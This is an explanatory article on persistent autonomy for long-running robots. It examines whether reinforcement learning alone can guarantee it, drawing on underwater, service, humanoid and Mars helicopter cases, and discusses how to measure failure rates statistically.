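# Persistent autonomy for robots and the limits of reinforcement learning

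## What persistent autonomy is, and the argument that reinforcement learning alone cannot deliver it

Persistent autonomy is a robot's ability to operate safely and usefully for long periods, in changing conditions, with little or no human help. Engineers want it most for robots that people can reach only slowly, at great expense or not at all, such as those on the seabed, underground or on other planets. Designers cannot anticipate everything such a robot will meet, so much of the research concerns robots that adapt. One way to adapt is reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions and keeps those that earn a higher score. Some of the actions it tries will be harmful, and on the seabed there may be nobody to repair the damage. How far a long-running robot can rely on reinforcement learning therefore depends on safety as well as on how well it learns.

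### Where the term comes from

Much of the early work on persistent autonomy dealt with underwater robots. Lane (2012), in *Persistent autonomy artificial intelligence or biomimesis?*, described the goal as robots that work unsupervised for long periods in unknown environments, adapt their purpose to events, learn from successes and failures, recover from errors and look after their own health. Lane expected such robots to get into difficulties and get out of them.

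David Lane, of Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, also worked on PANDORA, a European Union project on underwater vehicles. Lane, Maurelli and colleagues write in *Persistent autonomy* that after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, oil companies were looking for cheaper and safer ways to inspect and repair their subsea equipment more often. A vehicle that needs a ship overhead saves little money, so PANDORA aimed at missions of 12 to 48 hours or more without one. The team chose three tasks: inspecting a submerged structure, cleaning an anchor chain with a water jet that stirs up enough debris to blind the cameras, and turning a valve while swimming freely in front of it. The work took three and a half years and included field trials, according to *The PANDORA project* by Maurelli, Carreras and colleagues.

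In PANDORA, Lane and colleagues set the modest goal of reducing how often a stuck robot needs its operator. They proposed to count calls to the operator and failures from which the robot recovers automatically. Reinforcement learning played a limited role in their design. It helped to train the robot in set tasks and to correct its movements when an action failed. Other software maintained a model of the surroundings, checked whether actions were succeeding, and repaired the plan when they were not.

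Later definitions are stricter. *Robot Learning for Persistent Autonomy* (Kormushev and Ahmadzadeh, 2015) defines a persistently autonomous robot as one that performs missions over days or months, in dynamic and uncertain environments, "without need for human assistance". *Self-reflective experiential learning for persistent autonomy* (Zhou, 2019), a doctoral dissertation at the Colorado School of Mines, adds safety to the definition and also rules out human interventions. A single stranded robot violates a standard of no calls for help, but may still be consistent with the earlier standard of fewer calls.

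The meaning of "persistent autonomy" is still changing. In *PEPA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the term to a four-legged robot that operates in an office building and generates its own daily goals from a personality description. They criticize earlier work on long-running robots for assuming that people prescribe the objectives. The argument about reinforcement learning concerns the older sense, in which people set the goals and the robot must keep meeting them.

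### Automation, endurance and long-term autonomy

Many machines run for years with little attention, but most of them are not persistently autonomous. A factory welding robot is the clearest example. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers design the workspace together with such a robot, anticipate the variations and build in the responses. When something unexpected happens, human supervisors restore normal operation. The robot can run for years because people keep change out of its surroundings. In their account, autonomy begins when designers assume less about the surroundings and the robot has to make decisions that nobody specified.

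A robot's hardware can last for years even if the robot can operate without human help for only short periods. *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (Kunze, Hawes and colleagues, 2018) cites ocean gliders, simple low-powered craft, one of which covered 7,400 kilometres in 221 days, and NASA's rover Opportunity, which had by then spent more than 5,000 days on Mars. Yet scientists on Earth refined Opportunity's schedule every day. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for space missions, puts the longest continuous drive by a rover without ground controllers at some hundreds of metres, and adds that getting a rover out of a sand trap still takes extensive human intervention.

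Kunze and colleagues use the broader term long-term autonomy for robots that operate in complex real-world settings for weeks, months or years. They leave out factories and warehouses, for much the same reason that Gammelli and colleagues separate automation from autonomy. But their survey covers robots with very different amounts of human support, including service robots that researchers sent out at intervals, for instance once a day. Long-term autonomy in this sense depends mainly on duration and setting, whereas persistent autonomy also places a condition on the help a robot receives.

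### Reinforcement learning in one small example

A hypothetical wheeled robot carries parcels across a yard between two buildings. The trip takes 90 seconds on the paved path and 50 seconds across the lawn when it is dry. When the lawn is wet, a successful crossing takes 60 seconds, but on one trip in five the wheels sink in and the robot stays stuck. The robot has a moisture sensor but no built-in knowledge of lawns.

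The *state* is the information the robot's choice depends on, here "wet" or "dry". The *actions* are "path" and "lawn". After every trip the robot receives a *reward*, a number the designers assign to the outcome, such as minus 1 for each second of travel and minus 600 for a trip that ends in the mud. A *policy* is the rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does, such as "lawn when dry, path when wet". In a real robot the policy is often a neural network. Reinforcement learning tries actions and uses the resulting rewards to search for a policy that earns more reward.

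One simple method keeps an estimate for each of the four pairs of state and action, and after each trip moves the relevant estimate a little towards the reward just received:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

Suppose the estimate for the dry lawn is −90. A crossing in 50 seconds moves it to −86, and further crossings bring it close to −50. This is better than the path's −90, so the policy comes to select the lawn in dry weather. The true average for the wet lawn is 0.8 × (−60) + 0.2 × (−600) = −168, much worse than the path.

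However, the robot updates its estimate for an action only after taking that action. If it always took whichever action looked best so far, it might never try the lawn and never find the short cut. So it needs *exploration*, which means taking actions with uncertain outcomes to learn from them. A common rule is to choose at random on a small share of trips, say one in twenty. Now suppose that a few lucky wet crossings have left the estimate for the wet lawn at −60. The first sinking lowers it to −114, and from then on the policy prefers the path when the lawn is wet. The robot has to sink to learn this, although once is enough. If it keeps exploring at the same rate, it will choose the wet lawn on one wet trip in forty and get stuck on one in two hundred.

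Whether that is tolerable depends on whether the robot can recover. If it can reverse out of the mud, the parcel is late but work continues. This is a *task failure*, an attempt that misses its goal but leaves the robot able to continue. If somebody has to drag the robot out, the failure is *irreversible*, which here covers any damage, harm or stuck state that the robot cannot undo by itself.

In real problems, an action usually changes the situation the robot faces next, so the learner maximises a sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The discount factor γ is just below 1, which makes later rewards count slightly less. *Self-Reflective Learning Strategy for Persistent Autonomy of Aerial Manipulators* (Zhou, Zhang and Zhang, 2019) simulates a four-rotor drone with a three-jointed arm. The state contains positions, orientations and velocities, the actions are forces and torques, and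 γ is 0.99. The reward falls as the drone and its arm move away from their targets, and there is a heavy penalty for flying lower than 0.3 metres. The penalty marks a crash as bad but contains no information about which forces and torques lead to one.

### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

A policy learned by trial and error may stop changing once it is deployed. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the usual practice "train-then-fix". Engineers train the policy in simulation, through self-play or from expert demonstrations, then freeze it and deploy it. They used this approach for AlphaGo's Go match against Lee Sedol, and for the reinforcement learning systems that steer stratospheric balloons and control the plasma in experimental fusion reactors. The newest general-purpose robots mostly follow the same practice. Many of them run on vision-language-action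 models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. According to *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026), developers train most of these policies once, on a fixed set of skills, and deploy them without further updates.

The parcel robot's owners could likewise let it sink a thousand times in simulated mud, then switch exploration off and send it into the yard. With its policy frozen, the robot would take no experimental risks, but it also would not learn that a lorry has churned the lawn into ruts or that its worn tyres now slip on the path.

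The alternative is to let systems keep learning after deployment. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines continual reinforcement learning as the setting in which the best learners never stop learning. Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployed systems are in that setting. They see little excuse for not learning from a reward signal that is still available after deployment when the world is too complex for the policy to capture. They allow exceptions, such as a checkers program that has nothing left to learn because it has provably solved the game.

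Behdin and colleagues' two examples from commercial service are software, though. Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders has learned in service since 2021 and brings in over $30 million more a year. The makers of Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool, update it every couple of hours from users' reactions. When these systems make a mistake, a rider loses a few minutes or a programmer has to press an extra key. For physical robots, Behdin and colleagues argue that simulation differs from reality because friction and mass are hard to model exactly and parts wear. That is good evidence that robots need to adapt, but it doesn't show how serious their mistakes would be while they did so.

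Some recent systems fall between the two practices. In *VLRLA* (2026), the parameters of a vision-language-action model stay fixed during deployment, but the robot adapts its behaviour using a growing memory of past interactions and the rewards that followed them. Its memory of a new situation still comes from acting in that situation, so fixing the parameters does not remove the risk of trying things out.

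### The argument

A robot that meets a serious change therefore has either a frozen policy that may no longer work or a learning process that has to experiment. Zhou's dissertation explains most of why this is a problem: failures can be unavoidable during learning, and they usually require human help, which may be unavailable in space, underground or underwater. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their own strategy for deciding when to relearn "cannot guarantee zero failures" once a situation has changed significantly.

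1. A long mission brings changes in the robot, its task or its surroundings.
2. Some of these changes defeat the current policy.
3. Reinforcement learning by itself finds a new policy by trying actions whose outcomes are unknown.
4. Some of these actions cause failures, and some failures are beyond repair without people.
5. A robot that suffers such a failure is no longer persistently autonomous.

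Hence reinforcement learning alone cannot guarantee persistent autonomy.

The first premise is hardly disputed. Kunze and colleagues list changes on every timescale, including objects that move while the robot is watching, furniture that shifts between visits, plant growth and the seasons. Behdin and colleagues add changes in what people want from the robot and changes the robot causes by its own actions.

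Kormushev and Ahmadzadeh give a clear example of the second premise. Their underwater vehicle, the Girona500, has five thrusters, two of which drive it forwards. If one of those two fails, the vehicle can no longer manoeuvre as its normal controller commands. This is a *significant change*, meaning that the current policy no longer performs acceptably. The vehicle needs another policy to reach a place where people can recover it.

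The argument can fail at its third premise, because the same vehicle does not fit it. Kormushev and Ahmadzadeh use reinforcement learning to find the new policy, but the vehicle runs its trials on an on-board computer model of its own dynamics, adjusted for the broken thruster. Only the resulting policy goes to the real thrusters, so bad attempts waste only computing time. The method works because researchers had already measured the vehicle's dynamics and because a separate fault detector reports which thruster has failed, and by how much. If reinforcement learning includes learning inside an accurate model, the third premise is false, so "by itself" has to mean without a trustworthy model, or other prior knowledge, of what untried actions will do after the change.

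The word "alone" limits the argument to what trial and error can guarantee without models, fault detectors, planners, backup behaviours or human helpers. PANDORA never proposed to do without these, and Zhou and colleagues suggest combining their strategy with safer learning methods. The argument therefore refutes a position that the founders of the field did not hold, but it is useful for showing where a system must rely on its other parts.

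The word "guarantee" is just as important. A guarantee is a proved statement that failures will not occur or will stay below a stated rate. The fourth premise is that some exploratory actions end badly, and one possible disaster is enough to rule out a guarantee if nothing in the method bounds its probability. Showing that robots that relearn will break down in practice would also require knowing how often such actions end badly, which the premise does not specify. If every relearning carried an independent 1% chance of irreversible failure, a robot that relearned fifty times would have about a 60% chance of coming through unharmed. If the chance were one in a million, almost nobody would worry. The premises are equally consistent with both cases, so they support the claim that reinforcement learning alone cannot guarantee persistent autonomy, but not the claim that it will fail to achieve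 it.

Whether the fifth premise holds depends on how persistent autonomy is defined. It follows directly from Zhou's definition, which allows no human interventions. Under PANDORA's measure, a rescue is one more operator call, weighed against all the calls the robot avoided. The two standards coincide only where rescue is impossible, because there the first irreversible failure may end the mission.

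The argument is open to four objections. Many changes do not require relearning, because the old policy still works well enough. Designers can supply knowledge in advance through simulation, demonstrations or models, so the robot has less to learn through risky trial and error. Robots can recover from many failures by themselves, and people can often repair the rest. Finally, an operator who accepts some losses may not need zero failures, only a failure rate low enough for the mission.

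## What a robot needs to stay in operation for months

A robot that works for months has to survive many problems besides changes that its policy can't handle. In 2015, one well-documented group of service robots made seven runs, which ended because of software bugs, hardware faults and, in one case, a decorator who switched the robot off. Learning helps with some of what a robot must do for itself, but much of it depends on chargers, maps, schedulers and programs that restart other programs.

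### The STRANDS service robots

In 2014 and 2015, the European research project STRANDS ran wheeled robots in offices, with the security company G4S, and in a large care home in Vienna. In the offices, the robots looked for unusual activity and checked for open fire exits. In the care home, they guided visitors, displayed the daily menu and helped with walking therapy. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports that the robots operated for a combined 104 days and drove 116 kilometres over four deployments.

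The team counted a run as over when the robot had a failure it could not recover from or needed unplanned help from an expert. Because an idle robot can easily last a long time, the team also measured the share of permitted time, usually office hours, that the robot spent on tasks. This share was 51% in the deployment with the longest run.

The 104 days consisted of 43 separate runs. In 2014 the team hoped for 15 days without a break, but the best run lasted seven, mostly because the early software crashed or locked up. In 2015 the team aimed for 30 days and reached 28. That run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands, a fault that a firmware update later fixed. Of the seven runs that year, the decorator ended one, bugs in the team's software ended two, and faults in other people's software or hardware ended four. Typical causes were USB drivers, power cables and the network.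 A better-trained policy would probably have prevented few of these failures, if any.

### Energy and position

To operate for longer than one battery charge, a robot has to recharge without help. The STRANDS robots ran for up to 12 hours on a charge and docked themselves. Hawes and colleagues compare them with the CoBots, four office robots that could not dock themselves. The CoBots drove much farther, 1,006 kilometres over three years, but in 3,199 runs that averaged 23 minutes, while the STRANDS runs averaged 58 hours.

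The robot also has to stop work in time to reach the charger. In STRANDS, charging was a task in the same schedule as checking a fire door, so the scheduler could set aside time for it. Aircraft have less margin for error, and Kunze and colleagues regard energy as the fundamental obstacle to keeping them in the air for long. Some researchers plan flights to account for wind and rising warm air, while others let aircraft interrupt their work to recharge. Learning can improve a robot's estimate of how long a trip will take, and designers can write energy limits into a learning problem as constraints. But a robot should not have to learn by trial and error that it must return to the charger before its battery runs out.

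A robot needs to know where it is to find its charger. In the STRANDS buildings, the laser scanners picked up mostly walls and other fixed features, so the team could make a map once and keep it. Each time a robot docked, the software reset its estimated position to the dock's known location, so errors could build up only over a single outing.

Locating itself is harder for a robot outdoors, where the same place can look very different at night or in another season. Kunze and colleagues describe systems that keep several maps of one place and use whichever fits best. Deleting an old map is risky, because a map made useless by snow will be useful again when the snow melts. In another method, called teach and repeat, a person drives the robot along a route and the robot then repeats it by itself. One group used it for more than 140 kilometres of driving, some of it at night, with an autonomy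 rate of 99.6%. Learning clearly helps a robot locate itself, and the risk is small because the robot can learn from what its sensors record on ordinary trips, without trying actions whose outcome is uncertain.

### Detecting faults and restarting failed parts

The STRANDS software consisted of many separate programs that exchanged messages. If one crashed, the system relaunched it. Programs can also fail without crashing, so monitoring software restarted any that sent messages too infrequently. The developers wrote each program to cope with the absence of others, so the system could restart one without bringing down the rest. They also ran most subsystems only when the robot needed them, to save power and reduce the chance of errors. None of this requires learning, or even a diagnosis, because a restart returns a program to a state that worked before, whatever went wrong.

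A robot also needs ways to recover when it gets stuck. Robots in the STRANDS project monitored each drive between two points on the map and, if it failed, tried a list of recovery behaviours in turn. A robot that found no path could wait and try again, or clear its record of nearby obstacles in case it still included a person who had walked past. It could also reverse the way it had come, with its head camera turned backwards. If that failed too, it asked people nearby for help, by screen and voice.

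In the 2015 deployments, 900 of 2,288 recovery attempts succeeded, meaning that the robot had no new failure within a minute or a metre. A robot could make several failed attempts before one succeeded, so the share of problems it recovered from was higher than the share of attempts that succeeded. Some remedies rarely worked. For example, when a robot was stuck on carpet, the software commanded higher motor speeds, which freed it on 16 of 263 attempts.

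Many recoveries depended on people. When something pressed the robot's bumper, a hardware switch stopped it from driving, and somebody had to push it clear. This worked 177 times in 2015, and the team did not count these pushes as ending a run. Each push was still an *intervention*, meaning any human action, on site or remote, that a robot needs in order to continue. Zhou's definition of persistent autonomy allows no interventions, so long STRANDS runs that depended on passers-by do not meet it. This hardly matters in an office, where people walk past all day, but on the seabed the first pressed bumper could have ended the mission.

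The STRANDS robots could not cope with broken computer components or subtle network faults. Restarting a program does not repair the computer it runs on. Hawes and colleagues suggested building in redundancy, so that a robot could replace a failing component with a spare by itself.

Companies often improve a robot's hardware between generations. The American company Figure tested its second-generation humanoid robot at a BMW car plant for 11 months. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts. The forearm hardware failed most often, so engineers redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model, removing a circuit board and the moving cables. Learning might help a robot work around a weak forearm, but it would not repair the forearm. Figure also aimed for zero interventions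 per shift, counting each time a person had to pause or reset the robot, but it has not published how many there were.

### Choosing tasks and adapting to change

A robot with several duties has to decide what to do next and abandon any task that is not progressing. Each STRANDS task had a location, a maximum duration and a time window. The scheduler planned these tasks along with charging, database backups and overnight data processing, and it stopped any task that exceeded its maximum duration. The scheduler used learned predictions but did not need to learn anything itself.

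Route choice is the clearest example. Every time a robot drove between two neighbouring points on its map, the software recorded how long the drive took and whether it succeeded. It used these records to estimate the travel time and chance of success for each stretch at different times of day, then computed a route that favoured quick and reliable stretches. For example, if people often block a doorway at lunchtime, a robot can learn to take another corridor then and use the doorway again in the afternoon.

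The parcel robot in the yard learned in much the same way, by updating its estimates after each trip. But the STRANDS engineers had already confined their robots to parts of the building they knew were suitable and marked other areas as off limits, so a trip could still go badly, but a robot could not explore the staircase.

In the care home, the robots also learned when and where people wanted to use their information screens. To do this they had to explore, visiting some places at times when they were unsure whether anyone would be interested. A bad guess meant a wasted trip. The average number of successful interactions per day rose over the deployment, but without a control group it is unclear how much of the increase was due to learning.

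In the offices, a robot learned to recognise common patterns of movement from the first fifth of a person's path. Its score on a standard accuracy measure from 0 to 1 rose from 0.29 with the first week's data to 0.53 with five weeks' data. Hawes and colleagues hoped that robots that ran longer would collect more data, learn more and become more robust, and so run longer still. There is stronger evidence that learning improved the robots' service than that it lengthened their runs, because none of this learning addressed the kinds of failure that ended most of the 2015 runs.

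Robots don't always need to learn to stay in operation for a long time. In most of the fields that Kunze and colleagues surveyed, long-running systems used learning only partly or not at all. Service robots were the exception. They deal with people, furniture that gets moved and changing requests, whereas an ocean glider has one simple job and few obstacles.

### The endurance runs of 2026

Recent humanoid robots run on learned policies, and two companies have publicly shown them working for long periods. In May 2026 Figure livestreamed its third-generation robots sorting packages at a conveyor belt. The robots had to find each package's barcode and place the package with the barcode facing the belt. The company planned an eight-hour shift but kept extending it. According to heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*, three robots processed 249,560 packages in 200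 hours.

That is one package every 2.9 seconds. In an earlier ten-hour contest, a robot had averaged 2.83 seconds and a human intern 2.79. Progress had been fast. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February report for the research group Epoch AI, describes a one-hour demonstration in which a Figure robot was about four times slower than an average worker.

A battery lasts about four hours, so the robots took turns. When one ran low, another replaced it automatically, and the first went to a wireless charging station. The total matches the output of one robot working at a time, so three robots would have averaged about 67 hours of sorting each. The 200 hours are therefore the workstation's operating time, not any single robot's. A warehouse owner would care about the workstation's time, but a robot working alone on Mars has no replacement.

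Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, reported no failures, but heise notes that robots dropped some packages on the floor and placed others wrongly. Glitchwire (2026) quotes Adcock as saying that a robot that gets stuck, or whose policy meets an unfamiliar situation, "triggers an automatic reset", and that a robot with a fault walks to maintenance by itself. He therefore did not count dropped packages or resets as failures. The reset resembles the relaunching of crashed programs in STRANDS, but applies to a whole robot.

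*I'm Watching a Humanoid Robot Sort Packages*, an anonymous viewer's account, reports that after five or six missed grasps in a row, the robot raised its arms, repositioned its feet and started again. The viewer thought that about one package in a hundred flew off the side of the belt. If that rate held throughout, the robots lost some 2,500 packages, which would count as task failures because work continued. The viewer also suspected that somebody off camera was freeing stuck packages with a stick. That would count as an intervention, but one person's impression of part of a stream is weak evidence.

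In June the Chinese company AGIBOT livestreamed several of its robots inspecting tablet computers on a production line in Nanchang. AGIBOT (2026) reports that they performed 64,828 tasks in just over 64 hours over six days, with a success rate of 99.99%, or about six failures. This result required a lot of human work. Yicai's *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* reports that engineers resolved about 60 problems between the first deployment and the livestream, including lost commands and sensor errors that caused collisions.

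### From one task to a whole shop

AGIBOT used the same robot model, the Genie G2, for a harder test in November. Six robots worked for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store, through the lunchtime and evening rushes, the night and breakfast. NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* (2026) reports that they completed 1,730 tasks. These included 683 greetings, 369 item retrievals and deliveries, 277 rounds of shelf inspection and restocking, and 147 coffees. The rest were hot-food orders and table cleaning.

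Four robots passed the assessment and two did not. According to IT之家's *6 台智元机器人直播在便利店 24 小时打工，4 台成功“转正”*, the Chinese report on which NDTV drew, the restocking robot failed because it showed too little initiative to keep up with the shop. The cleaning robot failed because it left its set route and went outside during the night after coming across a full rubbish bin, which is an ordinary occurrence in a shop.

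IT之家 also reports AGIBOT's claim that the G2, running the company's newest model, can find the causes of its own failures and improve at shop work without human demonstrations or debugging. But the remedy given for the cleaning robot is to readjust its job rules, which sounds like work for engineers. AGIBOT has not disclosed how often operators intervened during the test or how often the robots needed charging or servicing, according to *Гуманоидные роботы AgiBot G2 целый день работали в круглосуточном магазине*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT.

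The factory and shop results are not directly comparable. AGIBOT measured the success of individual tasks in the factory but gave each robot in the shop a single pass or fail, and greeting a customer is easier than making coffee. Still, robots in a shop must keep handling situations that nobody anticipated. On the tablet production line, a robot repeats a few operations, and engineers can remove the causes of failure one by one.

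Rivière and Denain found that robots' reliability varies widely across the industry. Warehouse robots that pick up or unload goods succeed more than 99% of the time, because the task is simple and companies can design the surroundings to suit the robot. Robots from Physical Intelligence succeeded about 52% of the time on a set of varied challenge tasks that included unlocking a door with a key. Developers also rarely show that a robot can transfer a skill to new objects or places.

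Hours of operation therefore mean little without knowing how much the work varied. Figure's 200 hours are good evidence that humanoid hardware, charging and automatic resets can keep one station going for eight days, which is still far short of months. They are much weaker evidence of how long the same robots would last in a shop, and there is also a statistical limit to what a single run without failures can prove.

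### Reaching a safe state

A *fallback policy* is a simple behaviour, such as stopping or returning to base, that is known to be safe in stated conditions. The cleaning robot, for example, could have stopped beside the bin and waited for help. Standing still is usually safe for a wheeled robot in a shop, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air for long, and it may need the sensors that have just failed in order to land safely.

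According to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), engineers planned for the helicopter Ingenuity to make up to five test flights on Mars over 30 days, but it flew 72 times over almost three years. A downward-looking camera tracked features on the ground to help the helicopter estimate its speed. The engineers had designed this system for flat, pebbly terrain, but by January 2024 Ingenuity was among steep sand ripples with few features to track.

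On Flight 72, a short vertical hop, Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered, and began its descent 19 seconds after take-off. About a second later, its navigation system could no longer find enough surface features. NASA JPL thinks the helicopter most likely touched down with too much sideways speed, hit the slope of a sand ripple and tipped. The sudden movement overloaded the spinning rotor blades, and all four snapped. Ingenuity could still send weather and test data afterwards, but it never flew again.

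Ingenuity failed while following an engineered procedure outside the conditions it was designed for, not while trying out new actions to learn. A robot that never experiments can therefore also suffer an irreversible failure, so designers have to weigh the risks of relearning against the risks of carrying on unchanged.

Learning during the flight probably could not have saved Ingenuity. It was on the ground about 12 seconds after it ran out of surface features to track, and the images contained too little information to learn from. A sensor that did not depend on surface texture, or a rule against flying over ground with few features, might have helped, but either would have had to be in place before take-off. Fallback policies in general have to be prepared in advance, because a robot that needs one usually has no time left to experiment.

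The table lists the seven requirements and the part of the system that usually meets each one.

| Requirement | What the robot must do | Part that usually meets it | Where learning helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Recharge before the battery runs out | Charging station and scheduler; in a fleet, a replacement robot | Estimating how long trips take |
| Position | Know where it is, and how fast it is moving, well enough to work and get back | Maps, cameras, laser scanners and resets at known points | Recognising places as they change |
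| Health monitoring | Notice crashes, silent faults and failed movements | Message checks, time limits and navigation monitoring | Little in STRANDS |
| Restarting failed parts | Return software, or the whole robot, to a working state | Automatic relaunch and a list of recovery behaviours; spare parts for hardware | Avoiding places where failures recur |
| Choosing tasks | Fit work, charging and maintenance into the time available | Scheduler | Predicting when and where a task will be useful |
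| Adapting to change | Adjust routes, predictions or the policy itself | Learned models within limits set by engineers; for larger changes, often the engineers themselves | Central |
| Safe state | Stop, dock or land when nothing else works | Fallback policy prepared in advance | Little at the moment of need |

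## What counts as a failure, and what it takes to show there will be none

Figure's chief executive could report 200 hours without a failure because he did not count dropped packages. Judging whether a learning robot can avoid failure requires deciding which failures count and what evidence would show that they will not happen.

### Kinds of failure

Engineers divide a machine's dependability into several properties. *Reliability* is the probability that it does its job without failing over a stated time or number of attempts. *Safety* is freedom from failures that endanger people or property. *Availability* is the share of time the machine is ready for work.

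A robot can have one dependability property without the others. In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Dong, Zhao and Huang give the example of a policy that keeps a vehicle going in circles, which is safe but unacceptable. They trained a wheeled robot to avoid obstacles and graded its risk by its distance from the nearest one. They counted coming too close as a benign failure, and ending a run in a failure the robot could not recover from as a catastrophic one. Standard reinforcement learning did not improve the dependability properties they measured, so they concluded that designers have to write such properties into the training objective.

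A robot commits a *safety violation* when it breaks a stated safety limit, such as a minimum distance from people, whether or not anyone gets hurt. This can happen without a task failure, as when a robot brushes past a child at full speed but still delivers its parcel on time.

If a robot drops a parcel of books and picks it up again, the worst result is a late delivery. If the parcel contains glasses, the damage is irreversible, although the robot can carry on working. If it lands on somebody's foot, the drop is a safety violation too.

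If a robot gets stuck in a corner and can't get out by itself, the failure is irreversible and its availability is zero until somebody frees it, even though it has broken nothing and endangers nobody. A drone crash that breaks the rotors is an irreversible failure wherever it happens, but it endangers people only if there are people below.

The right measure therefore depends on the failure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) suggest availability when the loss grows with the length of the outage, and the probability of a failure-free mission when there is a natural mission time. For a long-running robot, availability suits task failures, and the probability of a failure-free mission suits irreversible ones.

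Operators can use either measure only if their records show what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a self-driving car's monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. When the log recorded only that the monitor had failed, not how, even a deliberately cautious analysis could dangerously overstate how well the monitor worked.

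### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose the parcel robot has made 500 trips across the yard without getting stuck. Its makers might make any of four claims:

1. No failure was observed. The robot did not get stuck on those 500 trips.
2. The failure rate is below a bound, with stated confidence. The makers are 95% confident that the robot gets stuck on fewer than 0.6% of trips.
3. Failure is impossible under a model. If the ground is never softer than a stated value and the tyres always have a stated grip, the wheels cannot sink.
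4. Failure is impossible.

Only the fourth claim is an unconditional guarantee, and nobody can prove it for a physical machine. Engineers normally use "guarantee" to mean the third claim, or a proved limit on the failure rate under similar assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof can contain mistakes, and that even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, not to the product itself. Better proof tools reduce the first problem but not the second. In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

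Even so, a proof can give engineers confidence that doesn't shrink as the mission gets longer. If they are 99% sure that a simple emergency stop has no design fault, they can be 99% sure that no such fault will ever cause a failure. By contrast, a robot with a constant failure rate, however small, will almost certainly fail if it runs for long enough. But such confidence is much harder to get for a large neural network.

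### The arithmetic of a clean record

If each attempt fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failure in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A robot that fails on average once in a hundred attempts has a 37% chance of completing a hundred without a failure, so a hundred successes in a row are weak evidence that a robot's failure rate is below 1%.

To find an upper bound on *p*, statisticians ask how high the failure rate could be before a clean record became a one-in-twenty fluke:

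(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/*n*

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, puts this upper bound on the failure rate at 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50, both at 95% confidence. A lower confidence level requires fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same method to policies trained by reinforcement learning, calculates that about 45 trials without a failure can establish a 5% bound at 90% confidence.

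The bound means that if the failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a record with no failures would turn up at most 5% of the time, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/*n*. To state a probability for the rate itself, an assessor has to start with a prior belief about it and update that belief with the test results.

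Littlewood and Strigini calculated the chance that a machine will keep running without failure, as judged by an assessor who starts out knowing nothing about its reliability. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). Such an assessor would therefore give a machine that has run for a week without failing an even chance of running for another week.

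### RL-100

In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) report 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials with real robot arms. They trained a separate policy for each of eight tasks. In the first of three training stages, people operated the arms remotely and a neural network learned to imitate them. This gave the robot a reasonable starting policy and kept its later exploration close to what a person would do.

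The second stage was reinforcement learning on stored data. The robot attempted the task, and the software used the recorded attempts to improve the policy. The software used a learned model of the task to predict each updated policy's score and rejected any update with a predicted gain below 5%. The robot then used the improved policy to collect more attempts for the next round. The third stage was a shorter period of reinforcement learning on the real robot, aimed at the rare failures that remained. In seven of the tasks, a person watched and pressed a key when the robot succeeded, which gave the robot a reward of 1.

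The robots had to:

- push a T-shaped block into a slot with 3 millimetres to spare on each side;
- push a curling stone to knock down toy bowling pins;
- pour nuts from a cup;
- unscrew a nut with a robot hand;
- fold a crumpled towel;
- place half an orange on a juicer;
- remove the squeezed orange;
- fold a cardboard box.

The better of two imitation-only policies succeeded 67.8% of the time on average. The second stage raised this to 91.8% and the third to 100%. The final policies were also fast. In the block task, the robot made 20 successful pushes in the time an expert operator took to make 17. In a shopping mall, the juicing robot served customers for about seven hours without a failure or any retraining.

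The thousand trials combine two versions of the policies. One refines each movement over ten steps and succeeded in all 450 trials. The other uses a single step, for speed, and succeeded in all 550, including 250 with towels. The team did not test the one-step version on removing the squeezed orange, so the perfect score does not cover that combination. They judged the test unsafe because the robot's movements could jump suddenly in the juicer's narrow, slippery cavity.

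It also leaves out the failures during learning. The robots made more than 7,000 practice attempts, many of them with policies that still failed often. Some mistakes could have been expensive, because forcing the block into the slot the wrong way round could fracture the tool on the end of the arm. A person could stop an attempt for safety, and Lei and colleagues describe resetting the robot and recovering from failures as remaining bottlenecks. Their result is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a reliable policy, but not that a robot can learn one without failing or without people nearby.

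### From a thousand trials to a month of work

If all 1,000 trials shared one failure rate, the 95% upper bound on it would be about 0.3%. But a cardboard box and a bowling pin pose different problems, so their failure rates may differ. Most combinations of task and version had 50 trials, which gives a bound of 5.8% for each. The one-step version of the towel task had 250 trials, which gives a bound of 1.2%.

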